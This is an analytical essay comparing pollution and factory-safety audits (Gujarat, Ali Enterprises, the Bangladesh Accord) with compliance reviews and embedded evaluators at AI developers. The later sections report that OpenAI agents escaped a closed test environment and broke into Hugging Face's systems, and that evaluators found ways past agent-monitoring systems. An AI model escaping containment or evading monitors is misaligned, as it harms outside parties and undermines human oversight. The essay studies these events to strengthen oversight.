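In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Auditors visit each plant for about a day in each of three seasons and measure its air emissions and wastewater. They send their report to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

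The court foresaw the conflict of interest and added safeguards. Audit teams must have scientific qualifications and renew their certificate every two years, and an audit firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board can disqualify auditors who file false reports and close plants that don't file a report.

Plants still chose and paid their auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that audit prices were too low for honest work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants both said that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, less than the cost of the sampling and laboratory tests alone.

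In this market a reputation for leniency brought auditors more work, although in principle concern for their reputation should discourage cheating. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the same researchers' report to their funder, adds that many of the most respected auditors had cut back or closed their audit businesses because they could not do accurate work at a profit. The board considered the audit reports too unreliable to act on. Plant owners had gone to court to end the audits, arguing that the board never followed them up.

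### The four changes

The researchers worked with the board on a sample of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 carried on as before. The new system differed in four ways:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
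- **Payment.** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool that the researchers had raised, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- **Repeat measurement.** Staff from independent engineering colleges measured the same pollutants again at the same places after a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements.

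For the fourth change, the researchers calculated a score for each pollutant:

score = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings

Suppose an auditor reports 120 units of dust, a repeat measurement gives 180, and the standard deviation is 60. The score is −1, meaning the auditor's reading was one standard deviation too low. The researchers averaged each auditor's scores for water and air pollutants. They then paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000 rupees.

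If each visit has an independent 20% chance of a repeat measurement, an auditor who invents the results of ten visits has an 89% chance that someone will re-measure at least one of them.

### What the repeat measurements found

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, where a reading is compliant but not suspiciously low. The colleges found only 19% in that range.

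Across all pollutants, about 56% of the repeat readings met the legal limits, and auditors falsely reported compliance for another 29%. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. If auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, these figures imply that about one in three readings reported as compliant under the old system was over the limit, compared with one in twelve under the new one.

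Staged visits can't account for most of the false reports. Plants knew the audit dates in advance and could have switched on their filters for the day, while the repeat measurements came unannounced, so some of the gap might not have been the auditors' fault. But plants under the new system also knew the audit dates, and the gap there was much smaller.

In 2010, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than at one under the old, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

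The new system did not end false reporting. Its auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the dust limit, but repeat measurements found only 14% in that range. About 30% of plants under the new system filed no audit report in either year, a share similar to that under the old system.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the improvement was in waste water, where pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group accounted for part of the overall difference, which shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. They defend the original figure because those plants had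 long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Pollution fell mainly at the dirtiest plants, many of which had been far above the limits. Waste water is commonly measured by how much oxygen it uses up as it decomposes. The average was about 300 milligrams per litre under the old system and 150 under the new one, but the limit for plants that discharge without further treatment is 30. Duflo and colleagues think the dirtiest plants responded most because the board saves its harshest penalties for them.

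In a simpler summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the research network J-PAL says that plants cut their emissions of air and water pollutants by 28%. This overstates the evidence on air pollution.

### Why nobody can say which change did the work

All 233 plants received the changes as a package, so comparing the two groups measures only the combined effect. The sample was too small to test each change separately.

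The changes also depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, they can look for a lenient one even when the fee is fixed, and repeat measurements do less to deter leniency because it still wins customers. If auditors are paid more but nobody re-measures, a plant can offer a bribe on top of the fee. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the tests.

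The timing suggests that paying auditors for accuracy made a difference. Pollution readings reported under the new system had been falling during 2009, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the accuracy bonus began in 2010, the readings jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump at the other plants. There is also some evidence that re-measurement mattered by itself. Late in the experiment, auditors whose work had recently been re-measured at one plant under the old system reported more accurately at other plants under that system. Neither comparison was randomized, so something else could explain the results.

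In a separate test of more frequent inspections, the researchers hired retired board staff to make extra visits to a random half of a larger group of plants, which raised the average from 1.4 inspections a year to 3.1. According to preliminary results in Duflo and colleagues' report to their funder, the board cited these plants for violations more than twice as often and sent them more closure warnings, but it did not impose significantly more financially costly penalties, such as closures. Pollution fell by 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

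These visits raised the probability of detection without raising the penalty. The board may also have already known about the worst polluters. But the margin of error is wide enough that extra inspections could have worked as well as the new audits.

### Gujarat after the experiment

In 2015 the board adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. Software now chooses the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL's account of the reform does not mention repeat measurements or paying auditors for accuracy.

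India's national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, later looked at audit reports from 26 industrial units for 2017 to 2019. It found that some of the auditors' chimney readings did not match the board's inspections or the plants' automatic monitors, and it published this in *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution. The chapter does not give the size or direction of the mismatches, so they may have been ordinary errors. The 26 units included refineries and power stations, whereas about nine in ten plants in the experiment made textiles.

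Only six of the 26 reports calculated the total amount of air pollution a unit released, and five of those got it wrong. The board had not raised the missing figures with the auditors. It was short of people, with 105 vacancies in a staff of 513. It also did not publish the audit reports, so outsiders could not easily check them either.

### Who reports more violations

Auditors also check working conditions in the factories that supply Western brands. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 such audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when:

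- the factory had paid for the audit;
- individual auditors had been to the factory before;
- the team had less experience or training;
- every member of the team was a man.

According to Hugill, Short and Toffel's (2021) summary, the same study compared audits paid for by the factory with audits paid for by the buyer.

These auditors were not assigned at random. Factories that pay for their own audits might be better run than the others, and a factory might have fewer violations on a second visit because it had fixed the problems from the first. The Gujarat experiment removes much of this doubt for systems in which the inspected firm both chooses and pays its auditor, but it does not settle the effects of training or mixed teams. The finding about returning auditors supports Gujarat's rule that plants must change audit firms after three years.

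### Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed over 250 workers, according to the International Accord, though early reports put the number near 300. Three weeks earlier, on 20 August, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, an international labour standard that covers health and safety. Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) reported in *Factory cleared for safety before deaths* that many of the dead had been trapped behind locked exits.

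Social Accountability International owned the standard. *Q & A*, which it wrote with its accreditation agency, says that the agency oversaw the firms that issued certificates and that one of them, the Italian company RINA, had certified Ali Enterprises. RINA had not made the visit itself. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, a subcontractor had carried out the audit.

RINA maintained that the factory had met the standard when auditors visited about two months earlier, and that conditions had changed by the time of the fire. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked there for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign that managers put up fire extinguishers only on the days auditors came. Both accounts could be partly true. If a manager unlocked a door for a visit and locked it again that evening, the auditor would have correctly recorded it as open.

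The factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, had ordered its own audits. In *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014), KiK said an independent third party had audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire safety problems were left. In the study of 17,000 audits, those ordered by buyers tended to report more violations, but KiK's audits still left a factory that workers could not escape from. Changing who pays would not have been enough here if the factory could prepare for each visit.

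The certificate may itself also have done harm. An article on the case carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre argues that neither the owners nor KiK had an incentive to improve safety once the factory was officially safe. This is plausible, but three weeks left little time for repairs, and the earlier clean audits probably mattered more to KiK than the certificate.

### The Bangladesh Accord

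In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,138 garment workers, by Just Style's count. The following month clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a binding five-year contract. Independent engineers inspected the factories that supplied the brands, published their findings and set deadlines for repairs. The brands had to stop buying from any factory that failed to make the repairs.

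Unlike the audits at Ali Enterprises, this arrangement let anyone, including a factory's workers, look up its faults after a visit, and a factory that ignored its faults could lose its customers. By July 2014 the engineers had completed more than 800 inspections, according to ISHN's *Progress report* (2014). Just Style reported that they found 97% of the factories lacked safe ways out. Common faults were lockable gates, poor lighting and goods stored in front of exits.

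Repairs took much longer than inspections, and structural work such as strengthening a column is slower and more expensive than removing a lock. At one point the Accord counted 81% of the faults from its first inspections as fixed, but only 107 factories had completed every repair on that first list, according to a summary in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*. NYU Stern (2017), a business school, counted only 79 factories that had passed a final inspection after four years, including those in a rival programme run by American brands. Hepburn read the Accord's data as showing that about half of the structural problems remained as the contract neared its end in 2018, with many of those repairs more than two years late.

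On 1 June 2020 the new RMG Sustainability Council took over the Accord's staff and inspections in Bangladesh. Brands, unions and factory owners each appoint six of its 18 directors, according to the International Accord, which succeeded the original agreement. The inspected industry therefore has a third of the votes. The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, reported that the council cannot legally force brands to leave a factory that makes no progress. Brands still have duties under the International Accord, which an office in Amsterdam oversees, so different organisations now handle inspections and the main penalty.

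By 30 September 2026 the programme had carried out 76,804 inspections at 1,766 factories. RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) shows that, three months earlier, inspectors had recorded 156,325 faults and verified 81% of them as corrected, leaving an average of about 17 faults per factory without a verified repair. Factories claimed to have fixed another 7% of the faults, or nearly 11,000, but inspectors had yet to confirm those repairs.

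The figure is no higher than the Accord's earlier 81%, but the two are not comparable. The earlier figure covered only faults found in first inspections and counted some repairs that factories had reported but inspectors had not verified. The later one includes about 60,000 faults that inspectors found afterwards. A simple percentage also gives a missing sign the same weight as a weak column. Since January 2026 the council has published separate figures for the faults most likely to cause deaths.

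The Accord's effect on safety is harder to measure than the Gujarat reform's because there was no comparison group of similar factories outside the Accord. *Five Years After Rana Plaza*, a New York University review, concluded that the foreign programmes had improved conditions in many factories but were not "panaceas".

### The case for letting firms pay

Letting a firm choose and pay its own auditor has practical advantages. The public does not have to fund the audit, and the firm can hire an auditor without waiting for a government to set up an inspectorate. The firm may also show more to an auditor it knows and trusts than to a stranger.

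Audits in Gujarat cost less partly because auditors skipped some of the work. Duflo and colleagues estimate that proper audits would cost about $400 more per plant each year, and the repeat measurements another $180. They value the fall in pollution at about $7,275 per plant, based on pollution charges from China and Colombia. They call the estimate tentative and cannot rule out that society gained nothing overall, mainly because they could not measure precisely what plants spent to cut pollution.

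There is little evidence on speed. Plants under the new system in Gujarat filed their reports about as often as the others, so assigning auditors centrally did not noticeably disrupt the process. But Gujarat already had certified auditors and a regulator to organise them. The Accord had to build its inspection system from nothing and took about a year to complete its first 800 inspections. A firm hiring its own auditor could have got a report sooner.

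Access is the most serious argument for letting firms choose their auditors. Gujarat's plants had to admit their assigned auditors because the law required an audit, and Bangladeshi factories admitted the Accord's engineers because their customers insisted. A firm under no such pressure can turn away an auditor it did not choose, and so can an AI developer that admits evaluators voluntarily. A trusted auditor may then see more than an independent one who is refused entry. Neither the Gujarat experiment nor the study of 17,000 audits measured how much firms reveal to different auditors, but returning auditors, who should know a factory best, reported fewer violations.

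Gujarat's current system is a possible compromise, since plants pay for the audit but cannot choose the auditor or bargain over the fee. The experiment did not test exactly this version, because the researchers paid for the audits from a pool. The system would be easier to copy in an industry with dozens of competent auditors than in one with only a few.

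## AI developers' written safety policies and reviews of compliance

Auditors in Gujarat could compare their readings with legal pollution limits. AI developers' safety frameworks contain few limits like that. Some of the companies' promises include a date or a number, but many depend on what the company considers sufficient or appropriate. A reviewer has to separate these two kinds of promises before looking at any evidence.

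### What the policies promise

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It covers four dangers: AI that helps people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, AI that helps well-funded teams make new kinds, AI that sabotages the organisations relying on it, and AI that automates research. Anthropic's main promise is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must state what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and whether the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

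OpenAI's equivalent is version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). According to the technology news site The Decoder, this version counts a capability as a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. OpenAI also promised to publish reports on its safeguards as well as its models' capabilities. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after an upcoming model called Astra neared a critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026.

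Most of these promises have one part that outsiders can test and another that the company decides for itself:

| Promise | What outsiders can test | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months | The publication dates | Which internal models are risky enough to include |
| Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect | The two dates | Whether to change the policy |
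| Anthropic reports tests by outside parties "as appropriate" | Whether a report mentions any | Whether outside tests were appropriate |
| OpenAI publishes reports on its safeguards | Whether a report exists | Whether the safeguards are good enough |
| OpenAI does not deploy a "High" capability model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Whether the model is on sale | What is sufficient |

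The newsletter ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, considered version 2 clearer than version 1. But it objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so OpenAI had committed to little. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a similar weakness. Homewood and colleagues quote a passage in which the company expects its concrete security measures "to evolve substantially". They suggest that the company specify which sources of new information it will rely on, how it will choose measures and who will be responsible for carrying them out.

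Many duties begin only when a company decides that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on its own tests and expert assessments. If it had decided the opposite, outsiders would have had little evidence to challenge that decision.

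Anthropic faced a similar decision in February 2026 and concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. But in its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. A promise like this is easier to check, because readers can see whether the report exists without knowing whether the model crossed the threshold.

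Version 3.4 has a higher threshold for automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

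In November 2026 OpenAI described how it contains models during research, monitors them in internal use and guards against misuse after release, but a description of current safeguards isn't necessarily a promise to keep them. Anthropic promises that its practices will match what it describes in a Risk Report, or that it will report noteworthy changes. A reviewer can therefore check each safeguard in the last report against what staff are doing now.

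### Departures that Anthropic disclosed

Outsiders know of some departures from Anthropic's policy because the company disclosed them. In October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic listed four:

- It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the placeholder tests of autonomy named in the policy without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether an update was necessary.
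- Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.
- Staff had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy.

Anthropic judged that none of these posed more than a minimal risk. The three-day delay mattered little. The missing techniques are more worrying, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, and Anthropic's own staff judged that this was unlikely to have happened. Readers also could not tell whether the list was complete.

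In the same announcement, Anthropic extended the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that the shorter deadline had led to rushed work. It also replaced the sixfold margin with a requirement to estimate informally how further development would affect test results, since nobody could yet calculate such a margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but in each case the company responded to a missed requirement by relaxing it, without needing outside approval.

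The company also assesses its own progress on the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of what it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of them by launching ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It is clear what meeting each goal requires, but launching a project does not necessarily make anything safer, and the public cannot read the internal report.

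More serious breaches might never become public. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. Under its policy, the company must promptly tell its board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. It "may" also tell the public, but it doesn't have to.

### Dropping the pause pledge

A company can also avoid a breach by changing its promise before it has to act on it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would have to wait. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced that version with version 3.0, which no longer contained the unconditional pledge.

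Anthropic argues in the introduction to version 3.4 that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If one pauses to build safeguards while the others continue, it says, the developers with the weakest protections determine the pace of development, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone.

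It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
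- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies, and will have to use its judgement.

Suppose Anthropic has a model past the threshold but can't show that it has contained the risk, and a rival with weak safeguards is two months behind. Releasing the model would breach the old pledge as worded. Under version 3.4, neither promise to delay applies, because the rival will soon have such a model and its safeguards are weak. Anthropic could release the model, explain its reasoning in a Risk Report and pass a compliance review. If the decision rested largely on a comparison with other developers' risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a second governing body, would have to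 approve the report.

Withdrawing a promise that the company expects to break has some merit, since outsiders who relied on it would be misled. Anthropic may also be right that a pause by one careful developer would mainly help careless ones. But the new conditions remove the duty to wait when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Homewood and colleagues had already cited the 2025 frameworks of Meta and OpenAI as examples of defining acceptable risk relative to what competitors deploy. If every developer does this, each can justify weaker safeguards by pointing to the others.

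Compliance reviews could help with this problem. Homewood and colleagues argue that the reviews would give each company evidence that its competitors are implementing their safeguards. Anthropic would need such evidence to know whether its second promise to delay applied.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate. A reviewer cannot test compliance with this provision, because the company complies whether or not it pauses.

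Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A reviewer covering the year to August 2026 would have to apply six versions, each to the months when it was in force, which the published log of changes makes possible. Some changes tightened the policy. For example, version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of Risk Reports and to request a review itself. Version 3.4 requires the company to disclose every redaction in the public reports, but it guarantees the fully unredacted version to only 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance were to receive it.

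OpenAI has spread its commitments over more than one document. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI 2026) explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The paper described full "safety cases", which are structured arguments about risk backed by evidence, as a goal, and said OpenAI was developing a framework to codify the practice. Until OpenAI adopts such a framework as policy, a reviewer could compare its conduct with the paper's guidelines but could hardly call a departure a breach.

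### The review that Homewood and colleagues propose

By May 2025, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 were the two companies that had committed to outside compliance reviews of their safety frameworks. OpenAI had made a narrower commitment to outside audits of its security controls. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy still promises a procedural review about once a year, but that promise does not specify the type of reviewer, guarantee access to particular records or require Anthropic to publish the result.

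Homewood and colleagues ask six questions about how to run such a review and suggest three levels of ambition for each:

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| What information do they use? | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical |
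| How do they assess compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a short list of controls | Against a detailed list of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The public learns the overall result; selected parties get a summary | The public gets a summary; selected parties get detailed results |
| What happens after a failure? | No delay to the company's plans | Delay of certain actions until the company complies in a few key areas | The same, with more key areas |
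| When? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit most large companies and know how to handle secrets, but have little experience with advanced AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but, according to Homewood and colleagues, had never done a compliance review. In November 2026, thezvi reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that both firms had since agreed to assess models inside OpenAI.

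Suppose a company promises to watch for people using its model to design weapons, and to act on what it finds. A reviewer could check this promise using the four kinds of information. An organisation chart naming the manager responsible is structural information. Written instructions for handling alerts and the tickets staff filed when alerts came in are procedural. The reviewer could get operational information by watching engineers handle an alert or interviewing them in private. For technical information, the reviewer could send the model test requests and check whether alerts appear in the system's logs.

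A company could have the manager and the instructions but nobody reading the alerts. Structural information would not reveal this, and procedural records might reveal it only if staff had failed to file tickets. Interviews and tests are therefore much more informative, but they also expose more secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach customer data at the bank Capital One. A company can reduce this risk through managed access, for example by recording which files each reviewer opens.

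Even at the comprehensive level, the proposal leaves the company with considerable control. The company hires the reviewers, chooses in advance which areas count as key, and need not delay its plans in response to findings it disagrees with. It can also withhold sources it considers particularly sensitive. Homewood and colleagues recommend choosing a reviewer that sells the company no other services, which removes one conflict of interest. Gujarat's reform went further by taking the choice of auditor away from the plant.

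The annual timetable also lets staff prepare. Homewood and colleagues warn of "review-time behavior", which a worker at Ali Enterprises described when he said managers put out fire extinguishers only for audits. The researchers see some advantage in linking reviews to model releases, because staff would then be on their best behaviour when the risk was greatest. But a review might delay a release, which companies would resist.

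Anthropic's policy also provides for a different kind of outside review, closer to an adequacy review, in which experts judge the reasoning in a Risk Report. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic promises to have their findings made public. But a review is required only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information readers would need to assess the conclusions.

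### One promise turned into controls

A reviewer can make a vague promise testable by breaking it into controls, which are specific procedures or technical measures that can be checked with yes-or-no questions. In an invented example from Homewood and colleagues, a company wants its safety case for a model to remain accurate after release, so it appoints two people to monitor it, sets up an escalation procedure and a system for sorting user feedback, reviews threats every quarter and holds a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of these controls.

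Anthropic's promise to publish Risk Reports could become eight controls:

| Control | Evidence | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| A new report appears within six months of the last one | Publication dates | A longer gap |
| The report describes the situation on a date no more than 30 days before publication | The date given in the report, checked against its contents | An earlier date |
| It covers every model available to the public on that date | Product lists, release notes and server records | A missing model |
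| It covers every internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than models in earlier reports | A list of internal models, checked against computing records; written reasons for each omission; staff interviews | A missing model that was doing large-scale, fully autonomous research, or an omission with no written reason |
| Safeguards still match the last report, or the next report explains the change | System logs, demonstrations by staff and the reviewer's own tests | A safeguard that was off for a week without explanation |
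| The public version discloses every redaction | Comparison with the full version | An undisclosed redaction |
| At least 200 employees receive the full version | Access records | Fewer than 200 |
| The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report, then promptly tell the board and the Trust | Dated approvals and messages | No approval, or more than seven days' delay |

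The written reasons, the week and the seven-day limit are invented details. Anthropic uses looser wording, promising to report "noteworthy" deviations and to inform the board "promptly". A reviewer would have to agree with the company on definitions of these terms before seeing the evidence, or either side could choose a definition that produced the result it wanted.

Anyone can check the first control from public documents, and can partly check the second and third. The fourth and fifth matter most for safety and are the hardest to test. The company's list of internal models may be incomplete. Safeguards can also use a lot of computing power, which gives a company a reason to switch them off when computing is scarce. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A minimalist review, limited to structural information, would probably miss an incomplete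 list or a disabled safeguard.

With only eight controls, the reviewer can test all of them instead of a random sample.

Anthropic could pass every test and still publish a report that badly underestimates the risk, for example if its staff again left out basic techniques when testing the models.

The deadlines also allow staff to use a riskier model internally for months before Anthropic must publish an analysis of it. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 1 September that describes the situation on 2 August, and staff start using a much riskier model internally on 3 August. The report does not have to cover that model. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that the risk is significantly greater, however long staff have already been using the model. If it determines this on 1 November, the analysis is due on 1 December, about four months after staff began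 using the model. A ninth control could shorten this delay by requiring a dated, written decision on each internal model's risks within, say, 14 days of its first use.

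## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

To check whether an AI developer kept a safeguard switched on, a reviewer has to see the company's logs and talk to the staff who run the safeguard. Before 2026, outside evaluators rarely had this kind of access. They usually tested a model over a remote connection shortly before its release and judged it by its answers.

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue for the use of embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work within an AI developer, usually in its offices, with about the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. Five of the paper's eight contributors belong to GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI.

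METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had already reviewed an Anthropic risk report. It drew on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). Its staff learned more than the public could, but they depended on what Anthropic provided.

### The first visits

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic. The company uses AI agents, models that carry out long tasks such as writing and running code with little supervision. It also has systems that monitor these agents for misbehaviour. The evaluator tried to get past some of this monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems.

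In this small pilot, one person attacked a subset of the monitoring, so the untested parts may have been better or worse. The exercise also tested how well a safeguard worked, which is closer to an adequacy review than a compliance review.

Two visits to OpenAI followed that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, sent one researcher each to test OpenAI's own system for monitoring agents. Under managed access, they could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities.

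OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two nonprofits could not reveal on their own that it had done so, so a reader of the summary can't tell whether something important is missing. OpenAI told the nonprofits it had patched every vulnerability in its production safeguards, but they did not verify the repairs. They assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it.

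The other visit followed an internal test in which OpenAI's agents escaped their closed environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating how the agents had behaved. They already knew that something had gone wrong, so they could concentrate on how it had happened rather than search for a hidden violation.

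Even so, they could not question the model involved, which might have shown whether it would behave the same way again. They also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. In South Africa, nuclear inspectors had compared a plant's operating records with its electricity use, and server data might have allowed a similar check of the agents' own records. There was so much material that METR and Redwood gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

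### What Amodei and Altman pledged

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave the break-in as one of two reasons for slowing AI development. He cited METR's investigation and described a swarm of agents that had attacked targets unrelated to its task. He warned against treating the incident as one company's failure, because Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

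Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He considered this compliance review the key to making any promise to slow development verifiable.

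Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged employee-like access the same day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support, though Nadella cautioned that a handful of organisations should not control the oversight.

Neither pledge came with a working model the companies could copy. Six days later, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. There was also no settled way to pay for them.

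### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Amodei pointed to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Charnock and colleagues cite other industries with on-site inspection, including nuclear power, meat production and drug manufacturing. Anthropic reasons that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so examiners have to work inside the bank to notice a danger before it reaches the public. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

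The most important difference between bank examiners and evaluators at AI companies is that a bank has to admit its examiners, who work for a regulator. An AI company admits evaluators under an agreement it chose to sign, and may decline to renew that agreement if it dislikes the findings.

Large banks also get more examiners, with whole teams of them and rotating staff, according to Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects six evaluators at an AI company to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell was commenting from outside, but the Hugging Face investigators had already had more material than they could read.

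A resident who shares an office with the people he inspects may also become reluctant to criticise them. Banks and power plants have used residents, which shows that the arrangement can last but not that residents stay critical. The nearest evidence from other fields is that returning factory auditors reported fewer violations, but this is weak evidence about residents because those auditors made only short visits.

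Familiarity also has benefits, because an evaluator who has followed many training runs should notice oddities sooner. Pearson made the same argument for routine visits to biological plants. Replacing part of the team every few months would keep some of that knowledge on site while making close friendships less likely.

### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space and company computers there. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes their access to internal systems as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the technical design of the models.

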